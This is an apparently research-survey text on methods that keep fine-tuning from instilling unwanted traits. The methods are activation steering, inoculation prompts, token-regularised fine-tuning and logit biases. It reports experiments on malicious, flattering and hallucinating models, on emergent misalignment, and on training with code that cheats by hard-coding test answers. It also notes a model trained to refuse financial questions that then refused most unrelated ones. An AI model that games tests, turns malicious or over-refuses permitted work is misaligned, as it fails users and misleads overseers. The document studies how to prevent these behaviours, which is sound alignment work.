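Grant and colleagues looked for the source of the push in the activation gradient, ∂L/∂h. They compared its direction with the trait direction v:

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

Because of the minus sign, C is positive when the training signal pushes the model toward more of the trait and negative when it pushes toward less. The researchers computed C for each token and averaged it over 200 malicious training sequences.

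Before any training, the average at layer 20 was 0.0122 without a vector and −0.0214 with the malice vector at strength 2, so the signal changed sign. Small values are expected because the activations have 3,584 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a cosine of about ±0.017. The 0.0122 is still meaningful because it is an average over a great many tokens, and the average along a random direction was close to zero.

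Adding any vector creates pressure against that vector. A random vector shifted the gradient along its own direction even more than the malice vector did along its direction. But the data had not been pushing the model along the random direction, so there was no push to reverse, and the signal along the malice direction stayed positive.

#### Overshoot

The pressure is easiest to understand as a correction for overshoot, as in the network with two weights. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) gives a one-dimensional version of the argument. Let a be the amount of the trait that the model itself contributes, a₀ the amount it starts with, and a† the amount that fits the training data best. During training, the trainer adds β from outside. The model then settles at the value of a that minimises

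J(a) = (w/2)(a + β − a†)² + (ρ/2)(a − a₀)²

The first term penalises a poor fit to the data, with weight w. The second, with weight ρ, represents the resistance of the weights to moving away from where they started. It is a simplification of how training behaves, and nobody adds it to the real loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a* = [w(a† − β) + ρa₀] / (w + ρ)

The trainer then removes β, and the model keeps a*. Compared with training without a push, the difference is

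−wβ / (w + ρ)

For example, suppose the model starts at 0, the data fits best at 1, w = 3 and ρ = 1. Ordinary training takes the model to 0.75. With a push of 1.5, the total starts at 1.5, which is too high, so training lowers the model's own contribution to −0.375, less of the trait than it had before training. A negative push has the reverse effect and leaves the model with more of the trait than ordinary training would. The paper describes the same reversal in its experiments on flattery.

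The starting point a₀ does not appear in the final difference, so a given push should lower the trait by the same amount whether or not the model already had it. Grant and colleagues found nearly the same reduction in the already malicious model as in the original one, with a gap of at most 2.8 points at every strength they tried on both.

Other measurements from their steered run fit the same account. With the vector present, the cosine moved towards zero during training, from −0.0226 to −0.0040 (measured on the first 100 sequences, so the starting value differs slightly from the one above). The pressure faded as the weights adapted to the vector. Measured on the same weights without the vector, the cosine rose from 0.0122 to 0.0308. Without the vector, the finished model falls further short of the malicious data than the original did, so further training on that data without the vector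 would presumably start moving it back towards malice. In the unprotected run, the cosine went from 0.0122 to −0.0041 because the model had learned the trait.

After training, Grant and colleagues removed the vector, ran each model on malicious text, and projected its layer-20 activations onto the malice direction. The unprotected model's projection was 5.7 higher than the original model's, and the steered model's was 7.0 lower. The steered model's projection had reached roughly that level during training and varied by only 0.6 over the second half of the run.

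#### What a single direction leaves out

However, the steered model is also more malicious than the original, scoring 33.3 compared with 0, even though its activations lie further from malice along the measured direction. Its remaining malice must come mostly from elsewhere in the network or from other directions at the same layer.

The strength sweep supports the same conclusion. The gradient cosine changes sign between strengths of 0.5 and 0.75, which is also about where adding more of the vector stops making the training text easier to predict. The change probably comes below 1 because the model is reading malicious text, which already moves its activations partway in the vector's direction. A model trained at strength 1 scored 63.3, though under the one-dimensional account it should have ended up less malicious than it began.

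Grant and colleagues also analyzed the full change that the vector makes to the gradient. About 65% of the change's squared size lies along a single direction, but that direction has a cosine of only 0.254 with the malice direction. They calculate that less than 8% of the total change lies along the malice direction. When they removed the gradient's component along it during training, steering became weaker but still gave some protection. Overshoot along the trait direction therefore explains why training counteracts the vector at all, and explains the reduction of existing traits rather well, but accounts for only part of the protection.

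#### Extreme strengths

In the formula, a model can compensate for a push of any size, but a real network can't compensate for very large ones. At strength 9, the models still wrote coherently, with a coherence score of about 89 in the experiment with capitals. At strengths of 100 and above, every model scored 0 for coherence and at most 0.3 for malice.

Ordinary steering moved the projection from −22.8 to about −30, where it stopped. A strength of 100 moved it to −862, and a strength of 500 moved it to −982. At 5,000 it swung wildly and ended at +32. These runs used an earlier version of the malice direction. Training has to move the activations far outside the range in which the later layers work to offset so large a vector. Forcing the gradient against malice for three passes through the data, without adding a vector, led to a similar collapse.

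The vector's strength therefore has two upper limits. The model breaks at a strength somewhere between 9 and 100, but a trainer who wants it to learn anything else from the same examples may have to keep the strength at 2 or lower.

### Does the layer matter?

A vector can be added to the hidden activations after any layer. If the site of an intervention matters, the layer might matter too.

Grant and colleagues measured the gradient cosine in the original model while adding the malice vector at one layer at a time, from layer 4 to layer 24. Each time, the cosine fell from the steered layer onward. The cosine at the steered layer was most negative for layers 4 (−0.0258) and 20 (−0.0214), so the initial pressure against the trait does not simply grow or shrink with depth. They repeated the measurement on Qwen3-4B at five layers between 20 and 29, using a direction for pirate speech, and the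 sign changed at all five. They took all these measurements before the first training step.

The shift probably extends to later layers because the residual stream carries the vector forward. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this in finished models by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. The effect would have survived the subtraction if the layers in between had already turned the vector into something else. In all 14 cases with a clear steering effect, subtracting the vector removed the effect until late in the network. The earliest subtraction layer at which much of the effect survived ranged from 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and from 18 to 25 in a Llama model.

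The tasks there were about words and involved no traits or training. If trait directions behave similarly, moving a vector from an early layer to a middle one might change the output only a little, since the late layers would still receive it. But the move would change which weights training can adapt to the vector.

How well steering works on a finished model depends somewhat on the layer. Turner and colleagues added a vector for the topic of weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers. The vector worked at the first layer, worked best around layer 6, and became less effective after that. At the best layer, the model mentioned weddings in over 90% of its texts, compared with about 2% without the vector.

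More evidence comes from vectors that stay in the model after training. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the original weights and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer. On maths problems, this matched full fine-tuning in six of seven models. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training about 245,000 numbers gave an average accuracy of 42.3%, compared with 41.3% for full fine-tuning. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the vectors recovered about 70% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

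In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, their later study, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at only one layer at a time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 14.3% when it sampled its answers. These are the averages over six maths benchmarks after training, with layers numbered from 0:

| Where the vector was trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 35.1% |
| Layer 14 | 40.0% |
| Layer 16 | 40.1% |
| Layer 23 | 20.9% |
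| Layer 24 | 21.1% |
| Layer 25 | 38.2% |
| Layer 27 (the last) | 29.4% |
| All layers | 42.9% |

Most layers work about equally well, but some do much worse. Adding the vector at layer 25 instead of layer 24 nearly doubles the accuracy. The researchers traced the failures at layers 23 and 24 to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, so a small detail of the architecture can make an otherwise suitable layer fail.

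Vectors trained at different layers also appear to improve the same skill in different ways, even when their accuracy is similar. By the time an early vector's effect reaches a later layer, it is almost perpendicular to the vector trained at that layer. Perpendicular vectors can sometimes produce the same behaviour, so the researchers tested this at layers 14 and 15 by training new vectors that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither new vector matched the original's accuracy.

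Depth can also affect what a model generalises, and the best depth can depend on the task. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) placed a LoRA adapter at a single layer and tested whether the model could apply something that its training examples only implied. For a dataset about risky and safe behaviour, a single adapter placed between roughly layers 20 and 30 did as well as adapters at every layer. For a dataset about a mathematical function, a single adapter worked in the early and middle layers but had low accuracy in the late ones, and adapting all layers at once failed almost completely.

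These findings make it unwise to assume that a result at one hidden layer holds at all the others. They don't show how a model behaves after a trainer removes a vector from layer 10 rather than layer 20, because the additions stay in place in the studies of trained vectors and adapters. Grant and colleagues chose layer 20 after searching over layers, and used the same relative depth in other models.

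### Other traits and other models

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and with malice on three more models. The last two columns give the gradient cosine before training without a vector, and how much the vector changed it:

| Trait and model | Strength | Score before training | Unprotected | Steered | Cosine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
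| Malice, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 0.0122 | −0.0336 |
| Flattery, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 | −0.0013 | −0.0220 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 0.0090 | −0.0526 |
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0233 | −0.0750 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0055 | −0.0293 |
| Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1.2 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.0011 | +0.0004 |
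| Optimism, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 | 0.0062 | −0.0393 |
| Malice, Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.0 | 90.4 | 42.2 | 0.0186 | −0.0420 |
| Malice, Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.2 | 92.6 | 62.5 | 0.0112 | −0.0360 |
| Malice, Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 0.0 | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.0034 | −0.0680 |

Steering lowered the final score in every case. It completely blocked the three style traits (pirate speech, capitals and Spanish). Optimism ended below its starting level, as expected from overshoot. The malice results for the other three models look weak partly because the researchers chose steering strengths by how much they weakened a harmless trait. At strength 9, the malice scores for these models fell to between 12.7 and 23.1.

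The gradient cosine is a rough guide at best. Llama has one of the largest changes in the table but one of the weaker results. Spanish hardly changes, yet steering blocks it entirely. The Spanish cosine is close to zero at strength 2 but clearly negative at both 1.5 and 3, so a measurement at a single strength can mislead.

The method failed most clearly on hallucination, meaning a habit of inventing facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still scored 86.0 even at strength 9, although the cosine had changed sign as it should. On Qwen3-4B, strength 3 only lowered the score from 99.2 without protection to 98.5. The training signal along the hallucination direction in that model was already negative before the researchers added the vector, so there was nothing to reverse. A general fault in the set-up is unlikely, because a pirate vector at the same strength in the same model cut pirate speech from 95.2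 to 2.5.

A second group, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), found much the same weakness. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, they trained three models on hallucination data with vectors at strengths up to 3. At the highest strength, hallucination was still at 77.3% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 94.6% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 70.0% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They steered the smaller Qwen model at layer 16 instead of layer 20, so the failure isn't limited to one layer. Inventing facts may be harder to capture in a single direction than talking like a pirate, but that is a guess.

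Tang and colleagues had mixed results in reducing flattery. At steering strength 3, it fell to 27.9% in Llama, but only to 59.8% in the smaller Qwen model and 76.4% in the larger one. The 59.8% is noticeably worse than the 37.1% that Grant and colleagues reached in the smaller Qwen model at strength 2, even though both groups steered at layer 20. Each of Tang and colleagues' figures comes from a single training run. They also found that steering changed how often the models refused harmful requests.

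A trait vector can also protect against other traits, though the effect is not symmetric. When Grant and colleagues added a malice vector at strength 5 while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on flattering data, flattery fell from 94.1 to 59.2. A flattery vector at strength 1.5 lowered it about as much, to 56.2. But when they trained the model on malicious data, a flattery vector at strength 5 lowered malice only from 91.7 to 81.4, while a malice vector at strength 1.5 lowered it to 44.5.

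This asymmetry was already visible in the gradient cosine before any training. At strength 5, the malice vector made the signal clearly negative along both the malice and flattery directions. The flattery vector made it clearly negative only along the flattery direction. At layer 20, it left the signal along the malice direction positive, at 0.007. The two vectors have similar lengths at that layer, so length doesn't explain the difference.

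## Making a trait prominent in the input

Steering needs access to a model's activations, which companies that sell fine-tuning as an online service don't usually provide. Their customers can still edit the training text, and Tan and colleagues ran most of their inoculation experiments this way, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Inoculation prompting makes the unwanted trait salient in the input, but "salient" can mean two things. Prominence is a property of the text. The prompt "You always speak in Spanish" names the trait, and any reader would notice it. Dependence is a property of the model. Its output depends on a piece of text if changing that text changes the output. Attribution methods measure dependence, and the simplest of them removes something and compares the results. For a prompt p, a question x and a training answer y, this gives

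D = log P(y | p, x) − log P(y | x)

D is positive if the prompt makes the answer more likely. It can be near zero even when the prompt names a trait in capital letters, if the prompt has little effect on the model's output. It can also be large for a prompt that looks harmless.

### The recipe and the first results

An instruction's position within the input also matters. Wichers and colleagues and Tan's team both published work on the same idea in October 2025, and both added an instruction while leaving the training answers unchanged. Tan's team put the instruction in the system prompt. Wichers's team put it in the user's message, because in early tests the model learned the intended skill less well when the instruction was in the system prompt. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the final malice score was 31.6 when the malice prompts were in the user's message, but only 13.2 when they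 were in the system prompt.

Tan's team trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish, then tested it on general questions. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. After training with an instruction to capitalise, it used almost no capitals but still answered in Spanish. However, the Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well.

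In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary training produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, cheating at simple tasks or unpopular tastes in art. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code.

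Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, only on Python solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to write such code, the model later cheated less and solved more problems properly than it did after ordinary training. With two of the four instructions, it even did better than before training. The researchers think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples.

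### Naming a trait without eliciting it

The content of the prompt matters. Tan and colleagues compared two similar system prompts for the insecure-code data. One described a model whose code often has a subtle error, and the other described a model that users often ask for code. Only the first reduced emergent misalignment. In Grant's experiments, neutral instructions left 95% of the malice that unprotected training produced, and random facts left 97%.

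We can't tell from these comparisons whether a prompt works because it names the trait or because the model responds to it. To study the response, Wichers's team measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it protected the model when used in training. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly generally protected the model better, with correlations of 0.90 for a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for cheating in a second model, Mixtral, and for sycophancy in maths. But the comparison included neutral and unrelated instructions, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

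The best test would be a prompt that names the trait but doesn't elicit it, and the evidence from such prompts conflicts. In the maths data where the user's guess is always right, every instruction that failed to raise sycophancy before training also failed to protect against it. Small changes in wording also mattered, with "Behave as if the above solution is correct" working much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Most instructions to praise the user didn't stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers, but they reduced the model's praise.

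Results from the Qwen2 base model suggest the opposite. None of the instructions made the model cheat before training, presumably because it didn't follow instructions, yet they reduced cheating afterwards. With Mixtral, a worked example of cheating used in place of an instruction also elicited no cheating before training but protected well against it afterwards.

These results may conflict less than they seem, because sampling answers is a crude way to measure dependence. Suppose an instruction raises the probability of a cheating answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The training data become much less surprising, so D is large, but a researcher who samples a few hundred answers will probably see no cheating. The base model may also have started to follow the instruction partway through training. Measuring D for these prompts before and during training would help distinguish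 these explanations.

Grant and colleagues found a similar case with steering. The pirate vector protected Qwen3-4B almost completely, but when they added it to the untrained model, the model scored only 0.1 for pirate speech. An intervention on either the prompt or the activations can therefore protect against a trait without visibly producing it.

Tan and colleagues also tested prompts that elicit a trait without naming it. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish under the system prompt "You are Bob." and in capitals under "You are Alice." They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with one of these prompts in place. "You are Bob." had about as strong an effect as the explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice." worked less well than the explicit instruction to capitalise, and the researchers don't know why.

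How forceful a prompt looks to a human reader seems to matter little. One of Grant's malice prompts, a line of swearing in capital letters followed by emoji, shifted the gradient less than four of the five calmer prompts did, and it reduced existing malice by about as much as they did. Overall, the evidence favours dependence over prominence, though the Qwen2 result is the main unresolved issue.

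### One prompt or several

Most work on inoculation uses one fixed prompt. In their main experiments, Grant's team instead drew one of three prompts at random for each training example, because a single prompt blocked almost everything, including traits they wanted to keep. They tested this on the malicious conversations in capital letters, where malice is the unwanted trait and capitals the harmless one:

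| Prompts to draw from | Malice score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| none | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| 4 | 49.1 | 62.7% |
| 5 | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| 10 | 81.4 | 97.3% |

On the ordinary malicious data, the final score was 1.7 with one prompt, 31.6 with three prompts and 75.7 with ten prompts, compared with 91.7 without protection. The trade-off is much like the one for steering, and no number of prompts blocked nearly all the malice while keeping the style.

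Varying the prompt weakens the protection, but it isn't obvious why. After training on flattering data, the average score was 5.6 with nine single prompts, but 41.1, 52.6 and 79.5 with sets of three, four and five prompts. Yet before training, the sets shifted the gradient along the flattery direction by amounts within the range of the single prompts. Grant and colleagues suggest that the protection depends on consistency from one training step to the next. A fixed prompt is also a more reliable cue for conditional learning, which may be part of the reason, but reliability alone can't explain the protection, since a fixed neutral prompt is just as reliable and hardly protects.

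The protection from three prompts also weakens during training. Malice rises gradually, whereas under steering it appears early and then levels off. With the three prompts, malice was 1.2 in a run with one pass through the data, compared with 31.6 after the usual three passes. Wichers's team saw signs of the same weakening in preliminary tests with longer training. A prompt that looks nearly perfect after a short run may therefore need another test after a long one.

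Prompts did better than steering in several other settings. Grant's team matched the strengths of the two methods as closely as they could by comparing their effects on a harmless trait. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the malice score was 0.9 with one prompt and 55.8 with the vector. Prompts also gave some protection against inventing facts, the trait on which steering did worst. In Qwen3-4B, where steering had almost no effect on this trait, prompts lowered the score from 99.2 to 56.3.

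#### Removing a trait the model already has

The ranking reverses for a model that has already learned the trait. When Grant's team continued training a malicious model on malicious data, steering removed most of the malice, while the three prompts made a difference of only 0.7 points. No set of one to ten prompts removed more than 1.6 points.

Single prompts did a little better on a milder model that started with a score of 34.3. Across six prompts, the final score averaged 4.8 points below that of continued training without protection, while steering ended 28.2 points below it. On models that had trained on malice for a shorter time, single prompts removed more, around 9 or 10 points, but steering still removed about 30.

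Explaining away accounts for this fairly well. A malicious model already predicts malicious text accurately, so adding a prompt for malice does little to improve its predictions. A vector can still overshoot, making the model more malicious than its training data, so the contrast may have more to do with the intervention's strength than with where it is applied. A prompt that overshot considerably might remove the trait too, but a prompt has no strength setting that a trainer can turn up.

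### What else a prompt blocks

Tan's Spanish instruction left most of the capitals in place, but Grant's team at first found that it removed nearly all of them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its own Spanish answers in capital letters. The same instruction cut the Spanish score from 97.7 to 1.1 and the capitals from 97% of letters to 3%. An irrelevant fact in the same position changed neither.

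Part of the difference came from the tokens on which the researchers computed the loss. Grant's team normally add up the loss over the whole conversation:

L(all) = L(system prompt) + L(user's message) + L(answer)

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Tan's team used, keeps only L(answer). With the full loss, the model also learns to predict the user's questions and the inoculation instruction itself. The last column shows how much of the capitals survived the Spanish instruction, as a share of what the model learned without it:

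| Spanish answers in the data | Training recipe | Capitals kept |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | loss on all tokens | 35% |
| Translated from English | loss on answers only | 92% |
| Translated from English | Tan's full recipe | 98% |
| Written by the model in Spanish | loss on all tokens | 3% |
| Written by the model in Spanish | Tan's full recipe | 58% |

Tan's full recipe also uses a smaller adapter, a learning rate ten times as high and a single pass through the data. The instruction blocked the Spanish almost completely in all five runs that used it, so the recipe mainly affected what else the instruction blocked.

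The loss may matter because predicting the instruction in every example trains the model to treat it as a marker of the whole context, which would tie every trait in the data to the instruction. Nobody has tested this, and the loss made much less difference on the malicious data in capitals. A single malice prompt kept 2% of the capitals with the full loss and 3% with the loss on answers only. With three prompts, the shares were 51% and 63%.

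An instruction can block a trait that it doesn't mention. On the same data, an instruction to write in capitals left only 18% of the malice, or 26% when the loss was computed only on answers. Conditional learning predicts this pattern, because a model that ties some of its new behaviour to a prompt may tie all of it. But neutral prompts and random facts always left at least 92% of the malice in these tests. A prompt seems to have to account for something in the data before other traits become tied to it. Tan's recipe again weakened the effect, with the capitals instruction leaving 79% of the malice.

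Steering can be more selective than prompting on similar data. The capitals vector left the Spanish trait almost unaffected, but under the same training procedure, the capitals prompts blocked both traits, whether Grant's team used one prompt or five. This is fairly direct evidence that where an intervention is applied can affect what a model learns, though only for one pair of traits and with the loss on all tokens.

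### What prompts do to the gradient

Prompts and vectors also differ in their effect on the activation gradient. The malice vector reverses the data's push toward malice, whereas the three malice prompts nearly cancel it. The malice prompts lowered the average gradient cosine along the malice direction from 0.0122 to 0.0023, while it was 0.0145 with neutral prompts.

The trained models differ in the same way. Training with steering moved the model's own activations away from malice. Training with the prompts moved them 2.2 units toward it, less than half as far as unprotected training did.

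Prompts don't seem to protect a model by cancelling the push toward malice. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues removed the part of the gradient along the malice direction at every layer, during one pass through the data. Without other protection, the model still reached a malice score of 89.6, compared with 90.0 normally, so cancelling the push along this direction is not enough to prevent the trait. With the prompts in place, removing the same part of the gradient changed the score only from 1.2 to 1.1, so the prompts don't seem to need this direction. Under steering, the removal raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, which shows that steering works partly through this direction.

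To see what else changes, the researchers subtracted the average gradient without an intervention from the average gradient with one for each of 200 malicious conversations. They then split the differences into principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen in turn to account for as much of the total squared size as possible. The first component accounted for 38.9% of the total for the three prompts and 65.2% for steering, so the change from the prompts was spread over more directions.

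We should roughly expect this, since a prompt's shift, unlike a vector's, varies from token to token. The spread persisted with a single prompt, where the first component accounted for 42.3%.

The first component for steering was also closer to the malice direction, with a cosine of 0.254 compared with 0.154 for the prompts. But that difference depends on the steering strength. At strength 9, the cosine for steering fell to 0.154, almost the same as the 0.152 for a single prompt. The methods therefore seem to differ in how concentrated the change is, but may not differ in how closely it aligns with malice.

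### Imitating a prompt with vectors

Grant's team built 28 vectors by averaging the shifts that the prompts produced. The vectors protected the model at least as well as the prompts, but the gradients under the vectors were less similar to the prompts' gradients than the gradients with no intervention were. The team built the vectors from half of the malicious data, 2,340 conversations, and compared the gradients on 200 conversations from the other half. The mismatch was just as clear for a single prompt, with an average similarity of 0.376 under the vectors and 0.634 with no intervention. The vectors were fairly similar to the ordinary malice direction, with a cosine of 0.61 at layer 20.

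Part of the mismatch may come from the shifts compounding, as Grant and colleagues point out. Let d(ℓ) be the full shift that the prompt causes at layer ℓ. If the layers passed the vectors on unchanged, the total shift at layer ℓ would be

d(1) + d(2) + … + d(ℓ)

instead of d(ℓ). If the prompt caused the same shift at every layer, the last layer would get 28 times too much. A better imitation would add at each layer only the part of the shift that earlier additions had not already produced. The researchers didn't establish that the activations under their vectors matched those under the prompts.

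Turning the strength down doesn't solve the problem. Across strengths from −3 to 3, the gradients at every layer most closely resembled the prompts' gradients when the strength was at or near zero. However, a single strength setting scales all 28 vectors together, so it can't correct for the shift building up with depth. An average also leaves out the differences between tokens.

Even so, the experiment shows that two interventions can protect a model about equally well while producing clearly different gradients. Similar malice scores are therefore weak evidence that interventions at two sites work the same way, and we cannot confidently predict that trained models will behave differently just because their gradients differed.

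### Penalising dependence on chosen tokens

A trainer can also leave the text alone and limit how much the model relies on parts of it. An early way to do this is to penalise the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input:

L → L + λ · Σ ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖²

Here f is the output score, and the sum runs over the inputs i that the model should ignore. Drucker and LeCun used a penalty on input gradients in the early 1990s to help small networks generalise. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez applied one to inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant. In one test, each training image of a handwritten digit had a grey patch in the corner that revealed which digit it was, and the penalty made the network learn from the digit instead of the patch.

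Gradients can miss a model's dependence on part of its input, because the function may be flat at the current input and steep elsewhere. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019), a later paper on debiasing, used attribution scores that add up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Classifiers of toxic comments often learn to treat words such as "gay" as signs of abuse, so Liu and Avci penalised attribution to these words.

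Wichers and colleagues addressed a similar problem by naming the misleading cue. In their restaurant data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in training, and the test data reversed the pattern. During training, they added an instruction stating that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings, whereas an attribution penalty would discourage the model from using the mention of ambiance. The best version of the instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern, while instructions about food or shoe size did much worse. Both methods can make the trained model rely less on the cue, even though they treat it in nearly opposite ways during training.

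#### Token-regularised fine-tuning

A recent method applies the idea of limiting dependence to emergent misalignment. Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, start from the fixed text that chat software places around every question. The part before the question, called the prefix, usually includes a default system prompt. Attention carries information from the prefix to later tokens through two vectors for each prefix token at each layer, a key and a value. Since tokens cannot attend to later ones, these keys and values are the same whatever the user asks. If training on bad financial advice changes them, it can also affect answers on every other subject.

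The researchers used attribution to check whether misaligned models depend on this text. They took models trained on bad financial advice and replaced ten tokens in one part of the prompt with similar ones, for example by changing a year or the case of a word. They repeated this ten times per question and averaged the alignment scores, where higher is better:

| Tokens replaced | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
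|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7 | 40.8 |
| before the question | 73.2 | 65.5 |
| in the question | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| after the question | 44.2 | 49.5 |

By this measure, the misaligned answers depended far more on the prefix than on the question. Yet the prefix did not make the trait prominent, since nothing in it mentions misalignment or finance.

Token-regularised fine-tuning penalises changes to the keys k and values v at chosen tokens. If k⁰ and v⁰ are their values in the original model, the new loss is

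L + λ · mean( ‖k − k⁰‖² / ‖k⁰‖² + ‖v − v⁰‖² / ‖v⁰‖² )

where the mean runs over the chosen tokens and all layers. Dividing by the original size makes the penalty comparable across layers. The model may still attend to the prefix as much as it likes, so the method doesn't forbid dependence in general. It discourages training from storing anything new there.

The researchers tested whether a model could learn bad advice in one field without becoming misaligned elsewhere. A good result is therefore a low alignment score in that field and a high one on general questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and legal advice, they found:

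| Training method | General questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5 | 13.3 |
| Good answers from other fields mixed in | 64.1 | 15.3 |
| KL penalty on those good answers | 68.8 | 20.3 |
| Token penalty on the prefix | 85.6 | 27.7 |
| Token penalty on the question | 91.0 | 79.0 |
| Token penalty on all tokens | 91.5 | 76.9 |

The penalty on the prefix kept most of the narrow behaviour and prevented much of its spread. The same form of penalty on the question stopped the model from learning much of the bad legal advice, so the choice of tokens makes a large difference. On a score that combines keeping the narrow behaviour and limiting its spread, the prefix penalty scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning and mixed-in data in 15 of 16 combinations of model and field.

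The penalty also worked for harmless behaviours. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to refuse financial questions, ordinary fine-tuning made it refuse 91% of unrelated questions too. With the penalty, it refused 47% of unrelated questions and still refused every financial one. Another model, trained to answer factual questions in a word or two, gave general answers averaging 17 words after ordinary training and 187 with the penalty. Its factual answers were equally short in both cases.

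The right tokens for the penalty differ between models. In Qwen3-8B, which has no default system prompt, the misalignment seemed to depend on the fixed tokens after the question. When the model was trained on bad financial advice, penalising changes at those tokens raised its general alignment score from 47.7 to 67.5. A trainer would have to find out which tokens the behaviour depends on before choosing where to apply the penalty.

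This method changes the loss, even though it targets particular parts of the input. The model sees the same text during training and afterwards, whereas inoculation prompting always adds a cue that disappears when training ends. Zhao's team found that the penalty produced weight updates substantially different from those of ordinary fine-tuning, while mixing in good answers produced updates similar to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

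The piggyback hypothesis doesn't fit easily with the results for neutral prompts. If training ties behaviour to whatever text all the examples share, then removing a fixed neutral prompt should remove some of the behaviour, but in Grant's experiments it removed almost none. This might be because the rest of the shared text stayed in place, but replacing the system prompt as well lowered the unprotected model's malice only slightly. Grant's test questions were similar to the training questions, whereas Zhao's clearest effects were on unrelated subjects. Shared tokens may therefore explain how a behaviour spreads to new subjects better than they explain the behaviour on familiar ones.

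## Adding a bias to the logits

A prompt changes the input to every layer. A trainer can instead intervene after the last layer, by adding a vector b to the logits z. The model then trains on softmax(z + b), and the trainer removes b after training.

For one token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is

∂L/∂z = softmax(z + b) − y

where y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. The chain rule then gives the gradient for any weight θ:

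∂L/∂θ = (∂z/∂θ)ᵀ · (softmax(z + b) − y)

The bias affects only the second factor, the error that travels back through the network, because no weight receives the bias as an input.

### Reversing the push

Suppose the next word is either flattering or neutral. The model gives the flattering word a probability of 0.1, but that word appears in the data half the time. The average error on its logit is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so gradient descent raises the logit and the model becomes more flattering.

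A probability of 0.1 corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.20. Adding a bias of 4.39 to the flattering word's logit moves the log-odds to +2.20 and the probability to 0.9. The error is now +0.4, so training lowers the logit as strongly as it previously raised it.

| Bias | Probability at the start, with the bias | Error | Final probability, without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
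| 1 | 0.23 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4.39 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that training continues until the biased model matches the data. With the largest bias, the model ends up much less flattering than it was before training.

Grant and colleagues measured this kind of sign change when they added a malice vector to the hidden activations. The reversal only requires a push that overshoots the data, so it can also happen when a trainer adds a bias to the logits.

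If the flattering word is always the correct one, the error is p − 1, which is never positive, so a bias can shrink the error almost to zero but can't reverse it. Real traits are less extreme at the level of single words, since even a malicious answer consists mostly of ordinary ones. A strong bias toward malice will therefore make the model overpredict malicious words at many positions, and the errors there will train the model away from malice.

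### What a constant bias can express

The simplest bias is the same at every position. The errors on one token's logit, summed over the whole dataset, equal the total probability the biased model assigns to the token minus the number of times the token occurs. If a token occurs 20 times and its probabilities add up to 60, training pushes its logit down overall.

If the biased model eventually fits the data exactly, then without the bias its probability for a token v is

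p(v | context) ∝ p_data(v | context) · e^(−b(v))

A bias of 2 on one word therefore divides that word's odds by about 7.4 in every context, relative to ordinary training.

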